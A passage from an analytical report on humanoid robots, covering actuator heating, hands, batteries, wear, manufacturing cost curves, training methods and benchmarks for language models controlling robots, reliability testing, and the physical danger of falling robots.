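joint torque = N × k × I

heat = I² × R

where N is the gear ratio, k is the motor's torque per amp, I is the current and R is the resistance of the windings. Doubling the load doubles the current and quadruples the heat. If the same motor lifted the same load through 10:1 gears instead of 100:1, it would need ten times the current and produce a hundred times the heat.

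A larger motor reduces the heat penalty. With five times the torque per amp and the same resistance, it would need only twice the current of the high-geared motor and produce four times the heat. Holding a load in place also takes current, so a robot that stands holding a tote keeps getting hotter.

Early G1s overheated badly. Knuhtsen and colleagues give these figures for the original robot and for the one on sale in June 2026:

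| | 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arms outstretched | 2 kg for a few seconds | 5 kg for about a minute |
| Arms bent | 2–3 kg for perhaps 2–3 minutes | 5 kg for 10–15 minutes |
| Cooling afterwards | About 30 minutes to function, probably an hour before real work | 5–10 minutes in light tote work |

Bending the arms makes such a difference because it brings the load closer to the shoulder. Holding a tote 60 centimetres from the shoulder takes about 2.1 times as much torque as holding it at 28 centimetres, ignoring the weight of the arm, and so produces about 4.6 times as much heat.

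The working time changes by even more than that because some heat escapes while the robot works. In a simple model, a joint that starts cool reaches its temperature limit after

t = c × ln(H / (H − H₀))

where H is the heat it produces, H₀ is the heat it can shed at that limit, and c is a time that depends on its size and cooling. Suppose c is six minutes. A joint producing 10% more heat than it can shed then lasts about 14 minutes, while one producing five times as much lasts about 80 seconds. At or below H₀, it never overheats. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a small improvement in a motor can greatly lengthen the time a robot can work.

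Unitree has tried to reduce both current and resistance. Reshaping a motor's magnets smooths its torque, which wastes less current, and packing in more copper lowers the resistance of the windings. The surrounding air cools most of the G1's body, though Unitree added active cooling around the pelvis in October 2025. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that Unitree's rival AgiBot has a liquid-cooled joint system. Liquid cooling can remove more heat but adds pumps, pipes and possible leaks.

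GXO's totes weigh 2 to 4 kilograms, within the G1's limit. But operators doing similar work told Knuhtsen and colleagues that the robot usually works for 10 to 15 minutes and then needs 5 to 10 minutes to cool. They put its utilisation at 50% to 67%. The warehouse could fill the gaps by buying a second robot.

Heat may be less of a problem in the repair job, where the robot spends much of its time looking and thinking. Turning a seized valve takes a short burst of force, which a motor can often supply without overheating. Carrying a steel radiator up three flights of stairs is much harder, because the radiator may weigh several times the G1's 5-kilogram load and the legs have to lift the robot too.

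### Hands and touch

A hand has to fit many small joints into a narrow space, and each one needs a motor or a cable to move it. If each of Optimus's 50 hand actuators cost as much as each of the 28 in its body, the hands would account for 64% of its total actuator cost. Small motors should be cheaper, but 50 of them still add assembly work and parts that can break. A gripper with one or two motors can hold a tote by its sides or handles, but a repair robot also needs to hold a screwdriver and pick up a washer it has dropped behind a pipe.

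City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that AgiLink, an AgiBot spin-off, has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands, and that one of its new models has touch sensors over its whole surface. It also reports that Chinese investors are moving money from complete robots and joints to hands and touch sensors. Larger orders would reduce the cost of hands most if several robot makers used the same one, because the supplier could spread the cost of tooling over all their orders.

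Touch sensors are a separate problem, because a hand can have enough joints and still be unable to measure how hard it is squeezing. Figure's fingertips, which detect three grams, are far more sensitive than freeing a valve requires. McKinsey finds that start-ups and research companies supply many of the leading touch sensors, and that no standard design has emerged. A few specialist suppliers make the wrist sensors that measure force and twist in every direction, and they have to calibrate them carefully, largely by hand.

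Cars and phones use few comparable sensors, so humanoid makers can't benefit from existing mass production as they do with cameras and batteries. Automatic calibration and a shared sensor design would relieve the shortage, but the robot would still have to learn how to use the measurements.

### Batteries

Agility's Digit charges for one hour for every two hours of work, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, so it can work only two-thirds of a shift. A spare battery could recover most of the lost time, adding up to 50% to the robot's working hours. At 5% to 10% of a $30,000 parts bill, the battery costs $1,500 to $3,000 before the maker's markup. The robot also needs a way to swap batteries without shutting down, which UBTECH's Walker S2 already has.

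However, a fresh battery doesn't cool hot motors. If a G1 can recharge while its motors cool, a spare battery saves less time.

The repair robot probably needs a better battery. In the earlier example, a 500-watt-hour battery lasted 70 to 88 minutes with an onboard Thor computer, which is too short for a two-hour visit. A bigger battery would last longer, but its weight would increase the load on every leg joint. The robot would benefit more from cells that store more energy per kilogram than from cheaper cells, since large companies already make cheaper cells for electric cars.

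### Wear

A humanoid has many moving parts, and a fault in one of them may stop the whole robot. If all the parts are equally reliable and fail independently at a steady rate, then

average time between robot failures = average time between part failures / number of parts

If each actuator lasted an average of 28,000 hours, a robot with 28 of them would have an actuator failure about every 1,000 hours. Adding 50 hand actuators of the same quality would shorten that interval to about 360 hours, or roughly nine weeks for a robot that runs 40 hours a week.

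Real robots have little publicly reported running time to compare with this. Gonzales notes that Figure reported more than 1,250 hours from its Figure 02 during 11 months at a BMW plant. City News Service reports that about a dozen Kuavo robots at a Chinese car-parts factory accumulated around 1,000 hours and completed over 60,000 parts in a year. At the reported 35 to 40 seconds a part, 60,000 parts take 580 to 670 hours, so the 1,000 hours is probably the total for the whole group, an average of fewer than 100 hours per robot.

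Knuhtsen and colleagues assume that a G1 lasts two years on two shifts a day. With 250 working days a year, eight-hour shifts and 60% utilisation, that is 4,800 running hours, nearly four times Figure's total at BMW. They say they have seen no results from repeated-use tests of the actuators. Todd assumes three years of continuous work, or about 26,000 hours, more than 20 times Figure's total.

Warranty costs are a poor guide to how robots wear in daily work. Unitree had a warranty reserve of 22 million yuan at the end of 2025, only 1.3% of that year's revenue, according to its prospectus. But many of its robots go to researchers, teachers and performers, and may run for far fewer hours than a warehouse robot. The prospectus also says that padding and sliding mounts reduce peak shocks by 30% to 50%, and that a gearbox built to withstand repeated impacts is still in trial production.

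Makers could resolve much of the uncertainty by running dozens of robots until they fail and publishing the results. Until then, joints that a technician can replace quickly would reduce downtime. A warehouse can keep spare joints on a shelf, but if a repair robot breaks down in a tenant's flat, someone may have to make another visit just to collect it.

### The learning curve

Manufacturers usually get cheaper as they make more, because workers and suppliers find better methods and the cost of tools is spread over more products. A learning curve assumes that cost falls by the same percentage each time production doubles:

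new cost = old cost × (1 − r)^d

where r is the reduction per doubling and d is the number of doublings. Todd starts with robots that cost $100,000 each and a world output of perhaps 10,000 a year. He assumes a 20% reduction per doubling, the rate for solar power. Ten doublings raise output about a thousandfold and reduce cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of its starting level. That brings the robot to roughly $10,700.

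The result depends heavily on the 20% cost reduction per doubling. Todd notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. After ten doublings, the robot would still cost about $60,000 at 5%, but about $600 at 40%.

Unitree's accounts suggest that its costs have fallen more slowly with each doubling of output so far. By the end of 2025, its total humanoid output had doubled about ten times since the first five robots, but its average production cost had fallen by only 21%, or about 2% per doubling. Five robots are a poor starting point, though. From the end of 2024, its total output doubled almost four times and its average cost fell by about 8% per doubling. At that rate, Todd's $100,000 robot would still cost about $43,000 after ten doublings.

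This is a rough test, because Unitree's mix of models changed. Unitree also sold more than 33,000 robot dogs with similar motors and gears from 2023 to 2025, so some of the learning may have happened before it sold a humanoid. More savings may come from the factory. At the end of 2025, Unitree's production machinery was worth only about 11 million yuan ($1.6 million), because people still did most of the assembly by hand.

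The G1 already costs about as much as the robot at the end of Todd's curve, but largely because it is smaller and simpler than a $100,000 robot, and it can't do the same work. Applying the curve to a full-size robot with good hands would be more useful, but nobody has published production costs for one over several doublings.

### From thousands of robots to a billion

Humanoid robot output has already passed Todd's figure of 10,000 a year. China shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, according to *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* in Global Times. That was about 80% of the world total, which implies about 18,000 worldwide. AgiBot alone shipped 9,700 in the first half of 2026. If its reported market share of 43.1% is right, the world total for those six months was about 22,500.

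Forecasts for all of 2026 vary widely. City News Service expects Chinese shipments of 62,500, although it starts from a higher 2025 count of about 18,000. ECNS cites a forecast that Chinese output will exceed 100,000 and could reach 200,000.

Few of these robots do a worker's job. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that up to 250 Unitree humanoids went into productive trials or deployments in 2025, less than 5% of those the company shipped. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Chinese regulators are examining whether robot companies' sales to state-backed projects reflect real commercial demand. If they don't, production could fall before larger volumes bring costs down.

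Unitree's prospectus cites a forecast that 605,700 humanoids will be sold worldwide in 2030, in a market worth $15 billion, or about $25,000 each. Todd's curve gives a similar cost of about $27,000 at that volume. Kiến Thức's *Unitree lên sàn bùng nổ* reports a lower forecast of just over 510,000 from the research company IDC.

Todd imagines much faster growth if robots become good enough to replace people in many physical jobs. He suggests demand could reach a billion robots a year, and converted car factories might meet it in under five years. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year, each weighing about 1,500 kilograms. If half of that output, by weight, went into 80-kilogram robots instead, the factories could make about 840 million robots a year.

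Comparing robots with cars by weight leaves out the parts that are hardest to make. Building a billion robots a year with 28 body actuators each would take 28 billion actuators, or about 310 for every car the world now makes. Hands like Optimus's would add another 50 billion. Car factories can press metal and mould plastic, but they don't have spare machines for making strain-wave gears. Todd acknowledges that a particular component could hold production back, and that scaling up would probably take much longer without car factories. If output started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled annually, it would take 17 years to reach a billion.

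Even a robot company with its own factory still has much to improve. According to Gonzales, Figure claims a capacity of 12,000 robots a year and has demonstrated a rate of one an hour. That rate would produce only 8,760 a year, even if the line never stopped. In April 2026, just over 80% of Figure's finished robots passed inspection the first time.

McKinsey identifies several parts that could become scarce much sooner:

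- Strain-wave gears come from a small group of manufacturers, and new production lines need special tools and long testing.
- Planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong straight push, have few makers and long delivery times.
- High-torque motors need rare-earth magnets, and China controls about 90% of the processing and refining capacity for them.

Manufacturers can work around some of these shortages. Unitree's joints use planetary gears instead of strain-wave gears, and other Chinese companies are copying the approach. More suppliers are entering the roller-screw market. ECNS reports that Shuanglin, which makes car-seat motors, has started producing the screws because it already knows how to machine threads and gears. But suppliers hesitate to build large factories before orders are certain, and robot makers can't promise large orders while the parts are expensive.

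Magnets are harder to replace. A low-geared joint avoids the difficult gear but needs a bigger motor, which usually takes more magnet material. McKinsey notes that changes to China's export licences have already disrupted supply, and that Elon Musk has said magnet shortages affected production of Optimus. If demand for magnets grows faster than mines and refineries can expand, magnet prices could rise as robot production increases, rather than fall as a learning curve predicts.

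## Teaching physical skill and testing whether it is reliable

A robot with cheap, sensitive hands would still have to learn to use them. Installing a model that explains plumbing well wouldn't give it this skill, because describing how to free a valve and freeing it are largely separate abilities.

### Why reasoning does not give manual skill

The instruction "put the box on the shelf" leaves out nearly everything needed to control a robot's motors. The robot has to place each finger, squeeze hard enough and respond if the box starts to slip. The right movements depend on the robot's joints and delays, and on the friction of the cardboard. People seldom write these details down, so a model trained on text has little to learn them from.

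*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested nine language models, each controlling a simulated Unitree G1 in ten tasks. The models wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task, kept its notes and code, and was then tested in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and details.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 scored runs. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But the nine models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 dishwasher runs, and no run ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

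Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that grasping was a persistent problem. Whenever a robot got a box onto the shelf, it had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. That might work for a tote, but not for a screwdriver. In a separate test, seven of the models broke a dish at least once, even though they had been told it was fragile.

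General ability still helps models control robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares 21 language models and finds that the better programmers usually control robots better too, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings). But programming skill does not explain the latest gains in robot control. GPT-6.2 Astra's average percentile on coding tests is 86, only seven points above GPT-6 Astra's, but its odds of outscoring a given rival on robot tasks are about six times as high. Google's Gemini 4 models improved more at coding, from 64 to 84, but their odds on robot tasks rose only by a factor of about 1.5.

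Playground believes the leading laboratories have started training their models specifically for robots, though it accepts that public results cannot confirm this. If it is right, a general model can learn manual skill, but only with training specific to that skill.

Better control software can make up for some of the clumsiness, as it did with the programs that Astra wrote for Si and colleagues. Laurente-Ticong describes a test by Robocurve in which GPT-6 or a later version of Astra had to stand three bottles upright using physical robot arms. New control tools let the model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for another AI response. With the same model, successes rose from five in ten attempts to ten in ten, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average AI cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13. Ten attempts is a small sample.

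### Four ways to train a robot

The most direct method is teleoperated demonstration. A person controls the robot through a headset or a matching pair of arms and repeats an action lasting 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. A computer records the camera images and joint positions, and training adjusts a network to reduce

error = average of (person's movement − network's movement)²

The network can only be as good as the demonstrations. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson on four weaknesses: operators usually feel no force at the wrists, have no sense of touch, can do little more with the fingers than open and close them, and achieve a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 centimetres. This is enough to fold a towel but not to start a screw. When a robot drifts from the demonstrated path, its cameras also record images unlike those in its training data, so its next movement may be worse. Developers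 therefore need to record people recovering from mistakes as well as doing the job correctly.

Videos of people are much cheaper to collect than robot data because they don't require a robot. But a video does not record how hard a hand squeezed, and a robot's hand may not be able to copy the movement. Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π₀, found that human video became useful as its models trained on more varied robot data. A model without that training represented human and robot actions separately, but with more of it the representations increasingly overlapped and the robot did better at new tasks. On this evidence, human video can supplement robot data but not replace it.

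In simulation, a robot can practise without breaking anything. Figure trained the balance controller for Helix 02 entirely in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and 200,000 simulated environments running at once. If each ran at normal speed, an hour of training would provide about 23 years of practice. Figure also varied the simulated conditions so that the controller would not depend on one set of them.

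Simulation works less well for hands. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, explains that gripping depends on tiny deformations and changing friction, which are very hard to measure or model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Walking can also fail on surfaces the simulation left out. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how Fauna Robotics' robot walked well on almost every surface until it tripped on a high-friction carpet. The company then bought a collection of carpets.

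Practice on real robots avoids that problem, but each attempt takes time, wears out parts and may need a person to reset the scene. A robot may also never find the right movement by chance in an unfamiliar situation. The HELP system combines practice with human corrections. Zhai and colleagues trained a second model to divide recordings into stretches in which the robot made progress, stood idle, caused a failure or recovered. They kept the progress and recoveries, so that the robot would not learn to imitate its mistakes. With the same amount of human correction, adding these recordings made the gains in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large.

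### From phone videos to thirty homes

Figure's Helix 2.5, released in September 2026, shows how a developer can combine these methods. It starts with Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. Contributors film themselves with a phone app or wearable cameras. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports more than 16 million videos. According to Леви in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, the collection was growing by 35 minutes of video every second, or about 50,000 hours a day, by the launch of Helix 2.5.

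Figure first trained the network on Index alone, starting from random numbers, a general first stage called pretraining. It then trained the network further on three chores, using data from places not used in the test. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 needed half as much of this task data as Helix 02.

For the test, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. It calls the results "zero-shot", which usually means without any examples. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"* points out that the robot had trained on all three chores, and that only the homes and objects were new. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules, and NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工* (2026) the success rate for each chore:

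| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | One minute per toy | 40% |
| Folding towels | The four corners of each towel within about an inch of one another | Three minutes per towel | 62% |
| Making a bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third, with the duvet smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 67% |

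The robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Figure gave no credit for partly finished chores and counted any safety intervention as a failure. It also trained a comparison model with the same design and task data but without Index. That model succeeded in 8% to 9% of trials, which is good evidence that pretraining on human video helped with these chores.

But Figure designed and ran the test itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently reviewed the results. The company has cautioned that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

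A warehouse does not need a robot that can work in unfamiliar rooms. Infobae reports that Helix 02 ran a logistics operation autonomously for 200 hours, using a model that depended on data from that site. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that now lets owners of other robots do something similar. Customers upload their own data, train one of the company's models on it and run the trained model over the internet. This suits the tote job, because the robot will work in the same aisle where its training data was collected, but a repair company cannot collect data in every flat before its first visit.

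### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg doubts that developers will soon have enough data for a general-purpose robot. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. At the 300 tokens a minute that Todd assumed, a person reading nonstop would get through about 16 trillion tokens in that time. The largest teleoperation dataset that Goldberg knew of in 2025 held about one year of robot data, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At one year of data per year, collecting as much data as those models were trained on would take about 100,000 years.

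Goldberg adds in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of teleoperation produce only eight hours of data. He expects skilled trades to be safe from robots for a long time.

The calculation assumes that data collection will not speed up. Ten thousand robots teleoperated day and night would close the gap in ten years, and at $30 an hour, operators' wages would total about $26 billion. That is a huge sum, but probably not an impossible one for a large company.

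It also matters how one measures data. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in Scientific American, estimated that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the largest language models trained on. Measured in time, though, four years is 25,000 times shorter than Goldberg's 100,000 years. Young children learn to handle many objects in those four years, so not every kind of learner needs 100,000 years. But robots currently learn far less from each hour than children do, and Goldberg thinks they may need more data than language models because physical skill is more complex.

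At its current rate, Index would reach 100,000 years of video in about 48 years. Figure says it is on a path to a hundredfold increase, which would cut this to well under a year. However, the gap Goldberg describes is in data that combines video with a robot's motor commands. He estimates that YouTube already has about 35,000 years of video, but this has not closed a third of the gap because it lacks those commands. First-person video shows the hands better but also lacks them.

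Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are fully general. Engineers would combine learned models with conventional methods, such as calculating an arm's path from its geometry, to make a robot reliable at one narrow job. It could then collect data while customers paid for its work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted more than 100 million packages. Robots moving totes could collect data in the same way, but even a million similar lifts would teach them little about a very different job such as plumbing. To get more varied data, they would have to move on to related jobs, such as unpacking the totes.

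### The missing sense of touch

Brooks argues that more data will not be enough if it is the wrong kind. He points out that engineers put data into a useful form before networks learned speech, images and language from it, although many people believe the networks learned from raw data. Engineers split sound into frequency bands, designed image networks to detect the same pattern anywhere in a picture, and broke text into tokens. They could draw on long experience of recording sound, pictures and writing so that people elsewhere could understand them. No comparable technology exists for recording and replaying touch.

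Human hands depend heavily on touch. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in the hairless skin of a hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations that occur when an object starts to slip. In an experiment by Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

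Brooks therefore thinks it a mistake to train humanoids mainly on video, as Figure and Tesla said in 2025 that they would. He also criticises what robots usually learn, which is to convert the current sensor readings directly into the next movement. People often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Brooks predicted in September 2025 that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. (His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, as do the humanoid makers.)

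The match experiment does not show that dexterity is impossible without touch, because the person still lit the match. She had learned the skill with normal fingers, but she had little time to adapt to losing touch. A robot that took four times as long could still be useful if it cost little per hour to run. Robots can also have touch sensors, as Figure's do, even if their training videos lack touch data. The developer would then need robot data to teach them what the sensor readings mean.

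The results from the 30 homes don't settle the argument, because toys, towels and bedding are soft or forgiving, and a robot can mostly handle them by sight. Holson had already listed folding towels among the tasks that need little force or touch. Better evidence for Brooks is that the arm failed when Qiao and colleagues tightened the fit between a disc and a rod. Evidence against him comes from Playground, which found that the leading system's odds on precision tasks rose 21-fold in three months, after no measurable progress in the year to August 2026.

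A test of Brooks's argument would train two otherwise identical robots, one with touch data and one without, and compare how well they handle seized valves and screw threads. Researchers are starting to collect touch data. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which a person's hand controls a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres away. The person feels forces from the robot hand's joints while sensors on its fingers and palm record what it touches.

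### Does more data predictably help?

Developers reply that robots improve predictably with more data, as language models have. They call such a relationship a scaling law, and it often has the form

error = a × D^(−b)

where D is the amount of data, a is a constant and b sets how quickly the error falls. If b is 0.3, halving the error takes about ten times as much data. If b is 0.1, it takes about 1,000 times as much. Progress can therefore be perfectly predictable and still too slow or expensive to be useful.

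Figure claims to have measured a scaling law for transfer from people to humanoids. According to NOWnews, Figure measured how accurately the model predicted physical movements, and accuracy improved as Figure added pretraining data. But better predictions don't necessarily mean more finished chores. The test in 30 homes compared success only with and without Index, which gives two data points, too few to establish a curve. To show a scaling law for useful work, Figure would have to train models on, say, 1%, 10% and 100% of Index and report how many beds each could make.

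If Figure ran its trials as described, its robot succeeded with new rooms and objects. In that case, it goes too far to say that the model cannot generalise at all, as others in the industry do according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). But the trials included no new chores, and a repairer often has to do something for the first time.

Other developers report large amounts of training data but no comparable test. Nature Will (2026) announced in October that it had trained a hand-control model, Natura-1, on more than a million hours of first-person human data. Its press release describes long, continuous autonomous work but gives no success rate.

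The fastest measured progress has come from general language models. Playground calculates that the leading system's odds of outscoring π₀ doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. On one benchmark with real robots, the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 of tokens. If the recent pace lasts another year, Playground expects the best model to finish nine in ten, at about $12 each. At the earlier, slower pace, it would finish about a quarter.

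The gap between those forecasts depends on very little data. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released within eight days of each other, accounted for most of the recent jump. They show that rapid progress is possible, but two releases are too little evidence for a buyer to sign a long contract that assumes it will continue.

### How errors add up

Even a robot that rarely fails at a single step may fail at a long job. If it must complete n steps and succeeds at each with probability p, then

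chance of finishing = pⁿ

For 20 steps at 99% each, this is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Nearly one job in five would fail.

A robot can do much better if it notices and repairs its mistakes. If it repairs a share r of them, the chance of getting through each step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. The table gives the chance of finishing all 20 steps.

| Success at each first attempt | Repairs no mistakes | Repairs half | Repairs nine in ten |
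|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

A robot that succeeds on the first try 95% of the time and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes finishes as many jobs as one that succeeds 99% of the time and fixes half. This is a good reason to train robots to recover from mistakes. 智东西 describes one of Figure's films, in which the robot missed an object, changed the angle of its hand and tried again.

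The formula can also give the success rate per step from the success rate for the whole task. Helix 2.5 put away every toy in 40% of trials. With about 14 toys a trial, it must have put away each toy successfully about 94% of the time, including any retries. At that rate, a 20-step repair would succeed only 27% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they may cluster in difficult conditions, such as a badly lit room.

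A robot can pick up a dropped toy, but it can't undo the water damage from a cracked pipe. In the repair job, the important skill is often noticing growing resistance and stopping before causing damage.

### How to judge a demonstration

A video can show that a robot did a task once. A buyer who wants to know how often it would succeed should ask five questions.

**Was it autonomous?** An operator may have controlled every movement, or only chosen the next object. The supplier should report all human help, including help given between steps. 智东西 notes that a person handed Figure's robot the basket in one of the company's tidying videos.

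To judge a robot's reliability from a film, readers need to know how many attempts the company made. If a robot succeeds one time in five, a company that films ten attempts has an 89% chance of recording at least one success. Figure's 420 trials are therefore more informative than its earlier dishwasher film, for which it did not disclose the number of attempts.

Working in new rooms, handling new objects and doing new tasks are separate tests of a robot. Helix 2.5 was tested on familiar chores in new rooms with new objects, but an ordinary repair visit may also involve a new task.

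A buyer judging a robot from a film needs to know how long the robot ran, because a four-minute film can't show overheating, wear or errors that occur once a shift. The buyer should also check the playback speed. Physical Intelligence labels a film of one customer's robot as running at twice normal speed, and anyone who missed the label would expect twice the robot's real output.

A person may have returned every object to its starting place between test attempts. In paid work, someone would have to do that, or the robot would have to work without it.

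Benchmark scores also need careful interpretation, because GPT-6 Astra scored 22% and 52% on the same simulated tasks depending on how commands were given. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) reports 48% on some of those tasks when Astra shared control with π₀.₅. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that Astra scored 74.8% on a different simulated benchmark from Nvidia, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised model on the leaderboard.

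These figures don't measure Astra's success rate at physical work in general. The best result on Nvidia's benchmark cost about $36 per success. Understanding Robots notes that Astra might not have come first on the earlier benchmark if it had included a couple more tasks of the kind Astra found difficult. The most useful benchmark for a buyer is a sample of the buyer's own jobs.

### What would count as proof

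The tote job is fairly easy to test because it repeats. If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, a standard rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a success rate of at least 99.9%, it would have to move 3,000 totes in a row without help, which takes 50 hours at 60 an hour. A longer test with a few failures could show the same thing. The test should include damaged totes, full belts and people crossing the aisle, each as often as it normally occurs in the warehouse. GXO's 100,000 totes would be ample evidence if the company also published how many needed human help.

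The repair job needs a different sample, because 3,000 visits to the same radiator would reveal little about the next building. The landlord should choose the buildings, keep them out of the robot's training data and send human repairers to a similar set of faults. A rule of thumb for the number of visits each group needs is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average success rate and d is the difference the trial should be able to detect. If people fix 80% of faults on the first visit and the landlord wants to know whether the robot manages only 70%, then p is 0.75, d is 0.1 and each group needs about 300 visits.

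Each visit should begin with the tenant's complaint and end when the heating works, with a check for leaks a few weeks later. Observers should record separately whether the robot found the right fault and whether it completed the physical repair. Otherwise, a robot that diagnoses well but can't turn valves may get the same score as one with the opposite problem, although the first might already be useful alongside a human repairer. The sample must also include some faults and fittings nobody trained the robot to handle.

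Rare damage takes longer to rule out than ordinary failure. The robot would need about 3,000 visits without a flood to show, with the same 95% confidence, that it floods fewer than one flat in 1,000. At three visits per working day, one robot would take four years and ten robots would take about five months. A person would have to stand by the stop valve for much of that time, since the landlord could not yet assume the robot was safe.

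## Making an autonomous body safe around people

The person who stands by the stop valve during those trial visits also has to keep clear of the robot. When an ordinary factory machine goes wrong, a worker can press a button to cut the power, and the machine stays where it is. A two-legged robot stays up only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls if someone cuts the power.

### The energy in a fall

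A falling robot releases energy of

E = m × g × h

where m is its mass, g is 9.81 m/s² and h is the height its centre of mass drops. A 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres has about 620 joules to lose, as much as a 10-kilogram toolbox dropped from 6.3 metres. (The true loss is slightly smaller, because the centre of mass stays a few centimetres above the floor when the robot lies flat.) If the robot topples stiffly, like a 1.8-metre pole, its head hits the floor at about 26 km/h. If its joints go slack, it may fold up and drop almost straight down in about half a second.

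Brooks argues that a large humanoid is much more dangerous than a small one, so people who have stood beside a small one may underestimate the risk. Doubling every length multiplies the mass by 2³, or eight, and he concludes that the robot's motors must then put in eight times as much energy. A fall releases 16 times as much energy, because the centre of mass also starts twice as high.

| Size of robot | Mass | Height of centre of mass | Energy in a fall |
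|---|---|---|---|
| Half size | 8.75 kg | 0.45 m | 39 J |
| Three-quarter size | 29.5 kg | 0.675 m | 196 J |
| Full size | 70 kg | 0.9 m | 620 J |

Real robots' proportions change somewhat with size. Brooks notes that a limb's strength depends on its cross-section, which only quadruples when the limb is scaled up to twice its length, so a bigger robot may need proportionally thicker legs, which add still more weight.

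Leaving the motors powered is a second source of danger. People walk with springy legs and store energy in their tendons. Brooks describes current humanoids as stiff machines that recover from a stumble by pumping in a lot of energy, which the legs then release by pushing against the ground. If the robot falls anyway, its legs can swing freely and hit whatever is in the way.

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, and recalls being much too close to a Digit when it fell. A commenter on his essay, who said they were one of Digit's developers, called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its separate work area, but Brooks was not persuaded.

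### Ways to reduce the danger, and their price

The safest way to stop a humanoid is usually to have it put down its load, kneel or sit, and then switch off. This takes a second or two and needs working motors. A small reserve battery could cover a power failure. Even if kneeling took five seconds at 1,000 watts, it would use 1.4 watt-hours, less than 0.3% of the 500-watt-hour battery in the earlier example. But a reserve battery would not help if a knee motor or the balance controller failed, so the site needs other protection too.

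**Separation** keeps people out of reach, at the price of floor space. A rough minimum distance is

D = v_p (t_d + t_s) + v_r t_d + ½ v_r t_s + L

where v_p and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot as they approach each other, t_d is the time the robot takes to detect the person, t_s is the time it takes to stop, and L is the length of floor it could fall across. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot at 1, and detection takes 0.2 seconds. A humanoid that needs 1.5 seconds to stop and could fall across 1.8 metres needs about 5.5 metres. A stable wheeled robot that stops in half a second needs about 1.6, plus the reach of its arms. Few warehouse aisles are long enough for a humanoid to stop every time someone comes within 5.5 metres and still get much done.

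Sensors can replace a fence if the machine is safe once it has slowed down. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced safety certification for an industrial arm that moves at up to 10 metres a second and adjusts its speed when it detects something nearby. The company calls it the first fenceless high-speed arm to meet both ISO 10218 and ISO 13849, the international standards for industrial robots and for safety-related controls, and hopes to use the same technology in humanoids. However, a humanoid can fall over when it stops, unlike an arm on a fixed base.

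**Lighter limbs and slower movements** reduce the energy of a blow, which is half the moving mass times the square of its speed. A 4-kilogram arm moving at 2 metres a second carries 8 joules. Halving its mass cuts this to 4 joules, and halving its speed cuts it to 2. But slower arms also reduce output. A robot that moves 60 totes an hour, and spends 20 seconds of each one-minute cycle moving its arms, would move 45 an hour if its arms moved at half the speed. Lighter arms may also have to carry lighter loads.

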